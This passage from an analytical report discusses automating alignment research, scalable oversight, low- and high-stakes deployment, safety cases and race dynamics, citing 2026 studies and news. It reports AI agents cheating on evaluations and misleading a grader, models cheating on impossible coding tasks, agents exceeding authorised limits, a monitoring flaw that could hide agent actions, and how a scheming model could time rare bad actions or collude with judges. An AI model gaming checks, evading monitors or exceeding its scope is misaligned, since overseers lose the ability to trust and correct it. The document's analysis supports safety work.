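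### What AI researchers have done so far

The most encouraging evidence concerns research with a clear metric. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw its scores and tried again, sharing results with the other four.

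The scoring made it hard to succeed by accident. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so failing to improve on even one test reduced the score to zero. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further test was hidden from them completely. On all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

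For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest because the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the researchers, and giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

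One of the experiments comes close to the plan for a short window. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was working to raise its score on that same audit, so the score is weaker evidence about faults outside the audit than the hidden tests were. The early version had also already received some alignment training. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" and notes that nobody tested whether the gains last through long reinforcement training on other tasks.

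The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the program that checked their proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure is weak evidence about a system that did try.

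AI has made some progress on oversight research too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Developers would face a version of this problem with each new generation of models. The task suited automation because the experimenters could score the strong model's final performance, which developers could not do for a model beyond their own ability.

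Agents do much worse when there is no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents, again based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

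The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data, and when they failed, it wrote a paper concluding that no signal of unfamiliar data could be found inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

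This is a mild example of what Bowkis and colleagues fear, a conclusion much stronger than the evidence behind it. Nguyen caught it after months of work on the same question, and few reviewers of AI-written alignment research will have that advantage.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which provide some evidence about how much AI critics can help a human judge. The reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. However, it listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at recognising good research than producing it, and that developers could use this gap to train better research agents. They cannot confirm the gap, because both papers were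 bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some members of the team also disclose that they are publicly sceptical of runaway AI progress. A partial rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, and the team plans to test stronger models. METR's more recent finding about evaluations designed by models, described earlier, is consistent with the team's results.

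Both of the rejected papers were empirical, the kind of work Carlsmith hopes to automate first. The agents' clear successes so far are in work with a metric, and capability research has more of that work. Chen and colleagues expect this difference to matter more over time. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. More dangerous faults may appear only when a system works for days, and testing a fix could then take many long runs. They therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. In the race model, slower feedback would probably lower λ_S, and the ratio would then fall unless ideas about oversight were also easier to find.

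### Eight years of work in two months

Optimists reply that AI labour will be so plentiful that alignment needs only a modest share of it. One calculation begins at handoff, when people stop playing a meaningful part in checking the research. It assumes that the AI systems surpass the top human experts in AI research, safety and philosophy, and that they try hard to do the right thing even on tasks that nobody can check. A company might then run 60,000 of them at once, each working 50 times as fast as a person, for a total of 3 million person-years of labour per year. If a fifth of them work on alignment, each of those 12,000 would do about eight years of work in two months and 25 years in six.

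On this view, things go badly after such a handoff only if takeoff is very fast or alignment is very hard. The person who made the figures acknowledges that they are guesses with very wide margins, but even a tenth as much labour would far exceed what the field has today.

The same calculation gives capability research 48,000 workers at the same speed. The value of the eight years of alignment work therefore depends on how far the systems advance in those two months. If AI software is doubling in quality every 4.5 months at handoff, it doubles less than once in that time, and the alignment researchers are studying roughly the system they will have to align. If it is doubling every two weeks, as at the end of Chan and colleagues' forecast, it doubles about four times, making it about 16 times as good, and early findings might concern a system that no longer exists. The later systems would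 also do more alignment research, but people could rely on it only if each generation had been aligned.

With so many AI researchers sharing the available computing power, each would have little for experiments, which would hold back both capability research and empirical alignment work. Conceptual work needs hardly any computing power, so they could pursue it almost without limit. But people are worst at judging this kind of work, and counting it as eight years of progress, as the calculation does, requires assuming that the AI systems are trustworthy on tasks nobody can check.

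Critics object that this assumes the hardest part of the problem has already been solved. They also doubt that safety research will benefit from AI as much as capability research does, and some think that only a pause would let it catch up. Supporters reply that the assumption concerns systems only somewhat better than human experts. Developers can test such systems repeatedly, and may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. Even the person who made the calculation sees about a 40 per cent chance that systems at this level would scheme without specific work to prevent it, and thinks they are unlikely to be aligned well enough without extra effort.

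This makes oversight research most valuable before handoff, when people are still deciding whether to trust the first AI researchers with work that humans can't fully check. AI might invent a better oversight method two months later, but developers would already have relied on the judgement of earlier AI systems to develop it.

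## How the stakes and setting of deployment change what oversight can guarantee

Developers can use an AI system to do research before they fully trust it, as long as a few mistakes can't do much harm. They can catch its errors and retrain it, so an oversight method only has to be right on average. If a single action could be ruinous, the method has to be right every time such an action is possible.

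### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defines a low-stakes setting as one where people care very little about any small number of decisions, but do care about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This requires, for example, that AI systems can't corrupt their own training or seize resources from people so quickly that something irreversible happens before retraining changes their behaviour. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can cause unacceptable harm before retraining takes effect.

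In the formal version, a system makes T decisions one after another, and two quantities describe the setting:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost. It is the largest possible difference in expected value between two outputs, assuming that the system is aligned from then on. (It has nothing to do with the ρ of stable arguments.)
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.

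The goal is to keep the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

O(ρk√T)

where the O allows for some constant multiple. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining, and the bound means something only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles the bound, so the average loss per decision falls as the system keeps working.

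Christiano argues that developers in a low-stakes setting don't have to foresee every tricky situation, because the system trains on the situations that actually arise. When circumstances change, it may behave badly until it adapts, but this does little harm. The main remaining difficulty is rewarding the right behaviour, which is the problem scalable oversight addresses. Oversight research therefore comes closest to being sufficient in these settings.

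The bound has been proved only for convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano still expects something similar to hold, because a training method that misses the best solution would hold back aligned and misaligned systems alike. He says contrary experimental results would change his mind.

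The bound also offers little over short periods. If the constant is 1, then until T exceeds k², the bound is no better than assuming that every decision goes as badly as possible. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and retrains daily would take 1,000 days to reach that point. Its real losses might be far smaller, but a takeoff of a few months would be over before the bound alone could rule out that worst case.

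Low stakes per decision do not make a setting safe either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people understood none of the pieces, because retraining corrects only what the judge recognises as wrong.

A reader commenting on *Low-stakes alignment* argued that existing techniques already solve the low-stakes problem well enough. If that were true, more oversight research would add little in the setting that suits it best. But Claude Opus 4.7 often tried to cheat on the impossible coding tasks mentioned earlier. Those tasks were artificial, but cheating that often is a failure of average behaviour, which a low-stakes solution is supposed to fix.

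### A safety case for contained AI research

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched one for a hypothetical company that uses a somewhat superhuman system for its own AI research. Much of the evidence it would need does not exist yet, and they wrote the sketch partly to find out what is missing.

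Under this strategy, developers choose a low-stakes setting, train the system through debate, obtain evidence that it is not holding back, and continue training it during deployment.

For the first step, the company runs two copies of the system. One answers developers' questions and helps them plan research, but it can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and leave it for, say, 12 hours. In that time it can use the datacentre's resources freely and do work that would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The questions are about AI research and exclude value judgements, because people are probably less biased about AI research.

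The system is less hypothetical than it was in 2025, because the best models can now finish some tasks that take people a working week.

The developers then have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by adopting any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
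3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

Signs that further training no longer helps would support the first claim, but training might have stopped at a local optimum. Buhl and colleagues suspect that exploration hacking is the most likely reason why that would happen, though they admit this is mostly a hunch. The safety case therefore assumes the exploration guarantees described earlier.

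The second claim is hard to test, because comparing all the system's answers with the truth would require having already solved the oversight problem. The sketch instead compares them with an imaginary computation that includes every argument and counterargument, with a judge evaluating each branch. Running this would take far too much computation, so debate follows a single branch. That branch can still be informative, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about who plays better, though it covers only a tiny part of what could have happened.

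Debate reaches the same answers as the full computation only if dishonest debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments. To prevent this, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which requires arguments to be stable. The full computation could also be wrong, since experienced researchers know some things that they can't justify step by step. A debater might also use one term in two senses in different parts of an argument. Cross-examination catches this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

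The remaining assumption is that the human input is good. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases will not. A model imitating people would judge most debates, so the developers have to show that the people's biases are limited and that the model imitates them faithfully. A scheming judge model might misreport human opinion, possibly in collusion with the system being trained. Developers could check human verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but people who judge mathematics well may not judge research plans well. Buhl and colleagues expect showing that the human input is good to be among the hardest parts of the case.

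To support the third claim, debate continues during deployment to evaluate every answer and action, and the developers retrain the system at regular intervals. A version of the model trained to check finished papers also debates each one several times, and developers use a paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a given flaw one time in ten, all five of five debates would miss it once in 100,000. But a flaw that exploits a bias shared by all the judges would pass all five.

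For the fourth claim, the sketch treats every error as if a highly capable adversary had chosen it. The datacentre can then do harm through false research, malicious code in its output or an escape by the agent. Buhl and colleagues work through the case of false research. They suppose that effective sabotage requires at least Z bad actions, and argue that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many in one run.

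This sketch could fail in several ways. Continued training might make the system capable enough to sabotage research in fewer steps, the agent might write papers that mislead without containing a false statement, or separate runs might coordinate despite the resets. Even supporters regard the low-stakes claim as the sketch's weakest part, partly because a persuasive system might talk developers out of following the procedure.

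UK AISI is fairly hopeful within these limits. According to its summary, if the three assumptions hold, debate would solve the problem of rewarding the right behaviour, and continued training would then control the system's own aims well enough for low-stakes use.

### How speed turns low stakes into high stakes

The three quantities in the argument give a simple upper limit on the average harm between one retraining and the next:

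average harm per interval ≤ ρ × ε × k

Containment lowers ρ by restricting what one action can do, better oversight lowers ε, and more frequent retraining lowers k. Halving any one of them halves the limit, so a developer can partly make up for poor oversight with tighter containment, and vice versa.

A setting can stop being low-stakes when the system runs faster, even if the model and the tasks stay the same. In an invented example, a setting can tolerate twenty bad decisions between retrainings. The system makes 1,000 decisions a day, retrains daily and gets 0.1 per cent of decisions wrong, so it makes one bad decision between retrainings on average. If the same system runs fifty times as fast and still retrains once a day, it makes fifty on average, which is more than the setting can tolerate.

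| Decisions per day | Retraining | Error rate | Bad decisions per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | daily | 0.1% | 1 |
| 50,000 | daily | 0.1% | 50 |
| 50,000 | every 29 minutes | 0.1% | 1 |
| 50,000 | daily | 0.002% | 1 |

If errors are independent, the slow system will practically never exceed twenty errors in a day, and the fast one has about a one in a million chance of staying within the limit. A scheming system's errors would not be independent. It could behave perfectly for twenty days and take 21 bad actions on the next, and its average would still be 0.1 per cent. The calculation in the safety case therefore needs a limit that holds within each interval, not just a low average over several weeks.

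The last two rows of the table show ways to restore the original margin, and both are hard. An error rate of 0.002 per cent is far lower than any in the experiments so far. Even Gemini 3 Flash, a strong judge in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, gave the wrong verdict 4 per cent of the time after reading debates. Retraining every 29 minutes is an engineering problem, but the judging has to keep up too. In the sketch, a datacentre running for 12 hours at a time produces two papers a day. If the agents work fifty times as fast, the datacentre produces 100 papers a day, and each run can last only about 14 minutes if it is to contain no more decisions than before. People could not read all those papers, so models would do nearly all the judging, and the case would depend even more on how faithfully those models imitate people.

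Faster research can also raise ρ. A more capable agent can do more harm with one action, and it may need fewer actions to sabotage a project. In a continuous takeoff, developers could reassess the setting with each new generation and find, for example, that it tolerates fifteen bad decisions, then ten. After a large jump, the old estimate could be badly wrong from the first day. This is one reason the sketch excludes extremely superhuman systems. Another is that such a system might use its knowledge of the training process to manipulate it.

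Errors that fall within the limit still add up. When the reward is imperfect, Buhl and colleagues put the total loss at

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so continued training never removes it. If 0.1 per cent of decisions are bad, the slow system makes 365 bad decisions a year and the fast one makes 18,250. Resetting the datacentre between runs helps stop the agent from combining bad decisions into one plan, but it does not remove errors from papers people have already accepted, and later research may build on those papers.

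### Scheming in a low-stakes setting

Some researchers think debate is probably adequate in low-stakes settings against schemers slightly smarter than people, if exploration is not a problem. They reason that a scheming model has to argue as convincingly as it can on most questions, or training will remove the behaviour.

The argument depends on bad behaviour being frequent enough for training to act on it. If a model makes 1,000 decisions a day and behaves badly in one of every 100,000, it does so about once every 100 days, which leaves very few examples to train on. Developers can tolerate such rare failures when the stakes are low, but when the stakes are high, a single failure may be disastrous, and a scheming model would not need to misbehave more often than that.

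The claim requires exploration, which is a substantial condition because nobody can yet reliably guarantee it. The sabotage tests described earlier could check the rest of the claim, at least for the first AI researchers.

### Three deployment regimes

Deploying the same system can be low-stakes in a sealed datacentre and high-stakes on the open internet. The table compares three deployment regimes, each defined by the tasks a system does, what it can affect, how developers contain it and how often they correct it.

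| | Contained internal research | Broad public use | Autonomous action with real-world access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single decision | A false result or hidden malicious code | Usually a poor answer, occasionally dangerous help | An irreversible act, such as an attack on outside computers |
| Decisions between corrections | Few, if runs are short | Very many, across all users | Many, over long tasks |
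| What reliable debate could provide | A limit on harmful errors per run, if containment holds | Good answers on average | No guarantee against a rare ruinous act |

Better oversight can do the most for safety in contained research. Such research is also worth doing, since Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems could do essential alignment research under these conditions that helps prevent later, high-stakes systems from causing a catastrophe. But the stakes depend on how people use the research. A false result that only wastes a week does little harm, but it could be disastrous if it leads the company to trust an unsafe successor. Developers can keep the stakes lower by repeating important experiments and by not relying on a single paper when deciding whether to trust a successor.

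In public use, each answer usually matters little, but there are many of them. A service that gives 100 million answers a day, 0.1 per cent of them bad, gives 100,000 bad answers between daily corrections. If nearly all of these just waste someone's time, the setting may still be low-stakes, and oversight that improves the average answer is worth having. Two kinds of harm need other safeguards. A single answer that helps someone build a weapon can do great damage. Millions of people might also accept slightly bad advice on the same subject for years, which is close to Christiano's slow deterioration.

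Guarantees based on averages are hardest to rely on when an AI acts autonomously. If one decision in 1,000 gives an agent a chance to do irreversible damage, an agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent could get every harmless decision right and every dangerous one wrong. Retraining after each decision would not help if the first dangerous error does unacceptable harm.

In such a setting, the third and fourth claims of the debate-based case both fail, because developers can't wait for mistakes and train them away, and a few errors are enough to cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the system propose many candidate actions and evaluating them by debate before it carries one out. This would allow mistakes to be corrected before they cause harm and might restore the third claim, but Buhl and colleagues think it would only partly restore the fourth. They also hope that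 judges' remaining mistakes would mostly concern unimportant matters. That seems plausible for honest errors, but a scheming system would look for important matters on which judges still make mistakes.

Long tasks make the problem worse because, as *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports, persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Limited internal use of one such model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. This is roughly how correction should work in a low-stakes setting, and it succeeded because people noticed the failures and the harm was tolerable.

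Internal use is often much less contained than the sketch requires. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. An agent with that access belongs in the third regime, even if no customer uses it. Formal rules do not yet fully account for this. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

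*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents after incidents in 2026. These incidents show that a safety argument cannot take for granted that containment works.

The safety case also requires a person or model to look at every action. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. Debate can't correct actions that never reach it, so in the invented setting that tolerates twenty bad decisions, a few hundred unseen bad ones could exceed the limit many times over, however good the judge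 is.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases like those in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

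Under this position, companies would make their case earlier. A case made only just before release does not cover training, when the model's behaviour is least certain and a model that can use tools can already do harm.

Under the initial guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should check the training data for such flaws. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Graders that assign rewards should not see the model's written reasoning, since training might otherwise teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes using models from the training run, store records where agents can't alter them, and have monitors that pause a run automatically.

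These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure they would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put developers far ahead of current practice.

Most of the measures limit the harm a bad action can do or how long it goes uncorrected. Some should also make bad actions rarer, but none of those The Indian Express lists provides an estimate of how often the model would still err on work that people can't check. Scalable oversight research could supply that estimate, or at least an upper limit on the error rate. Without either, a developer can argue that it has many safeguards but can't calculate whether they are enough.

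For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before broader internal use. By 18 November, it had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among OpenAI's new processes and reports that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must also pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment.

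During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. As models gain more access, the company depends more on their alignment and on other controls. The evidence about alignment therefore has to be strongest for models with the most access, because that is where a guarantee based on average behaviour is least reliable.

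According to ITHome, OpenAI has also built a control that halts research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The fast system in the invented example makes about twenty decisions in that time, compared with 50,000 between daily retrainings. That is a large improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. If nobody recognises the problem for a day, the system still makes about 50,000 decisions, so the control's value also depends on oversight to detect the problem sooner.

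Specialists in safety assurance want AI companies to borrow more from industries that already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the alignment community's current approach and uses methods from those industries to rework existing sketches into a case about deceptive models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Keeping a safety case current is much harder in AI than in aviation, because an aircraft can fly for decades in much the same form, whereas an AI system's case may be out of date as soon as the model gets new training or tools. In a slow takeoff, a three-month review of each generation could finish before the next one arrives. If generations are two weeks apart, developers must either wait for the review or rely on a case written for a weaker system.

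## What racing does to the use of oversight methods

A developer that waits three months for a safety review may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't wait. This pressure is separate from takeoff speed. If takeoff lasted ten years but five companies stayed within a few weeks of one another throughout, each would have years to use a new oversight method but could fall behind by spending a month on it. Conversely, developers who could complete the transition in six months might agree to stop for a year halfway through, which would give oversight researchers 18 months.

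Competition may even make progress more gradual. Paul Christiano expects small steps partly because, when many people are trying to build something valuable, someone usually builds a slightly worse version first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks a single project could find an important idea that everyone else missed and get far ahead. If Christiano is right, overseers face small capability gaps, but the leading company has little time to work on oversight before its rivals catch up. If Yudkowsky is right, the leading company has more time, but the capability gaps are large. Small steps and unhurried developers, the conditions that make oversight research look most valuable, may therefore not occur together.

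### What oversight costs and what it returns

Oversight takes judges' time and computing power, and it slows the developer down. Suppose people judge 10,000 debates to train a model that will judge the rest, and each debate takes half an hour. That is 5,000 hours of work, which 50 full-time judges could finish in two and a half weeks. If producing an answer takes 10 units of computing and judging it takes 1, adding a critic that uses 2 units raises the total from 11 to 13, or by about 18 per cent. A company can meet both needs by hiring more judges and buying more chips, although it could also use those chips to make the model more capable.

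Money is less useful for reducing delay, because each round of training and repair has to finish before the next can start. If each round takes five weeks, four rounds take twenty weeks, no matter how many judges the company employs.

In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained with a critic reached slightly higher accuracy and stayed near its peak for longer. Customers will pay for more reliable models, so this kind of oversight recovers part of its cost. They are less likely to pay extra for oversight that catches a scheming model that behaves well in all ordinary use.

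A reputation for safety can also help a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence, and this approach works only for practices that job candidates hear about.

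### Spending a lead

Suppose a company has a 24-month development programme and is three months ahead of its nearest rival. An oversight method that adds 10 per cent to the schedule delays the company by 2.4 months, so it still finishes first. A method that adds 25 per cent delays it by 6 months, so it finishes three months behind. The company falls behind if the method adds more than 12.5 per cent.

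In practice, a company can only estimate its lead. If it thinks any lead between zero and six months is equally likely, the chance that a method fits within the lead falls steadily as the method takes longer.

| Added to the schedule | Cost in months | Chance that the method fits within the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 60% |
| 15% | 3.6 | 40% |
| 25% | 6.0 | 0% |

Now suppose that the method with a 25 per cent overhead catches 90 per cent of dangerous errors, the one with a 10 per cent overhead catches 60 per cent, and the company uses a method only if it fits. The first method never fits, so it catches none of the errors, while the second fits 60 per cent of the time and so catches 36 per cent on average. Making the first method more accurate would change nothing, but cutting its overhead to 10 per cent would let it catch 54 per cent.

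Research that reduces the time, labour or computing needed for oversight is therefore likely to be worth most when developers are racing. It might reduce the number of human verdicts a judge model needs, or produce a training set-up that works without many rounds of repair. The 150-word limit that Kenton and colleagues put on their critics also saves some computing. A method can also save time elsewhere in development. If the 25 per cent method spares the company four months of failed training runs, it adds only two months overall and fits the schedule. These savings help only if the method works on the systems that need overseeing.

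A faster takeoff changes which oversight methods a developer can use without losing its lead. If AI speeds up all development work tenfold, for the rival as well, the programme takes 2.4 months and the three-month lead shrinks to about nine days. A method that still adds 10 per cent to the programme takes about seven days, which is within the lead. But three weeks of human judging goes from less than a quarter of the lead to more than twice the lead. In a fast race, reducing the human time that oversight requires matters more than reducing the computing it uses.

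Companies may also become less willing to give up some of their lead for oversight just when oversight becomes more important. Chan and colleagues expect automated AI research to give a company a major competitive edge, and think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

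### Why a cautious developer might keep racing

A company might keep racing because it thinks its rivals are more dangerous. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), imagines a company that sees about an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly itself, and only 60 per cent if someone else does. Such a company would expect stopping on its own to make a good outcome less likely.

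Slowing down is less drastic than stopping. Suppose careful oversight would raise this company's own chance from 80 to 90 per cent, but would hand the lead to the rival with probability q. The chance of a good outcome is then

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q

This is better than 80 per cent as long as q is below one third. With the uncertain lead in the table, a company using a method that adds 5 per cent loses its lead 20 per cent of the time and has an 84 per cent chance of a good outcome. With a method that adds 10 per cent, it loses its lead 40 per cent of the time, and the chance of a good outcome falls to 78 per cent. A company that cares only about a good outcome would therefore use the first method and reject the second. It would accept the second if that method added 8 per cent instead of 10.

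The argument depends heavily on the 60 per cent figure. If the rival would do as well as the company does when the company hurries, oversight is worth using even if the company will probably lose its lead as a result. Every company can tell itself that its rivals are less careful, but they can't all be right. If they all believe this, each may skip an oversight method that it would use if the others did too.

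Amodei thinks Anthropic's example influences other companies more when it is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. He doesn't think the second race makes up for the first, because he considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate.

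### How much developers will pay

In December 2022, Christiano discussed this question in writing with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Christiano guessed that alignment would receive 5 to 50 per cent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent.

Christiano and Alfour disagreed less about delay. Christiano expected developers to delay by about three to six months if the risks looked significant but fairly subtle, and by one to two years in his median scenario among those that go badly. He thought institutions and politics would make a longer delay difficult. Alfour agreed with these figures, largely because the companies at the frontier already worried about the risks. On a 24-month programme, a delay of three to six months would allow a method that adds 12.5 to 25 per cent to development time, while one to two years would allow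 one that adds 50 to 100 per cent.

Alfour was more worried that the money would achieve little. He argued that funders have trouble recognising good alignment research, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish it from spending on public relations after a small accident. Christiano suspected Alfour would say much of the spending wasn't real alignment work. His example of work they might classify differently was using AI assistants to help people supervise AI more carefully, which is scalable oversight. Part of the gap between their investment figures may therefore come from disagreement about whether oversight research counts as alignment work.

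Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about what would persuade companies to slow down. Christiano thought experiments would probably produce convincing evidence, such as an AI system that behaves well until it can incapacitate its overseer and then does so on its first attempt. Alfour thought that bad behaviour in a laboratory would not persuade companies, and that a capable system would not misbehave in the real world until it expected to succeed. Christiano accepted that a demonstration might slow companies only briefly if nobody could fix the problem or say precisely how large the risk was.

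### What developers gave up in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the rule in the invented example, where the company spends no more time on safety than its lead allows.

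Anthropic was more generous in releasing its Mythos model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise scathing about the company, cites Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Four months is within Christiano's range for subtle risks. But this was a delay in release, and a company can keep developing its next model while withholding the current one from customers.

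After its agents broke out of their permitted limits, OpenAI paused some reinforcement training for two weeks in the summer, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's claim that the September pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI has since resumed frontier training. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions show that OpenAI will give up time and revenue when it finds a clear problem. They are weaker evidence of how much it would give up to look for hidden problems. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to hold Astra back.

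Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an incident, moved the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities) from November to January, at least six weeks later. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says this is very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead, so by Anthropic's own figures it was willing to give up a good part of a typical lead to take precautions.

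The company is using the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving more than 100 others. It is also reviewing its training environments and data, and will delay again if it is dissatisfied with its safeguards in January. If 150 people moved out of a technical staff of 2,000 (an invented total), the shift alone would be 7.5 per cent, above Alfour's range. However, much of that effort may go into security, and protecting weights does not help anyone judge a model's work.

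### How much time the delays buy

Delaying a training run by six weeks delays dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's view that this research will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) expects it to make up for nearly all. The median estimate from the AI Futures Project, where he works and which models AI progress, is that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

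Oversight researchers can still use the six weeks to improve how the company will train and judge the next model. But a company can lose noticeable ground to its rivals and, on Lifland's estimate, still give these researchers very little extra time before the systems they are most worried about exist.

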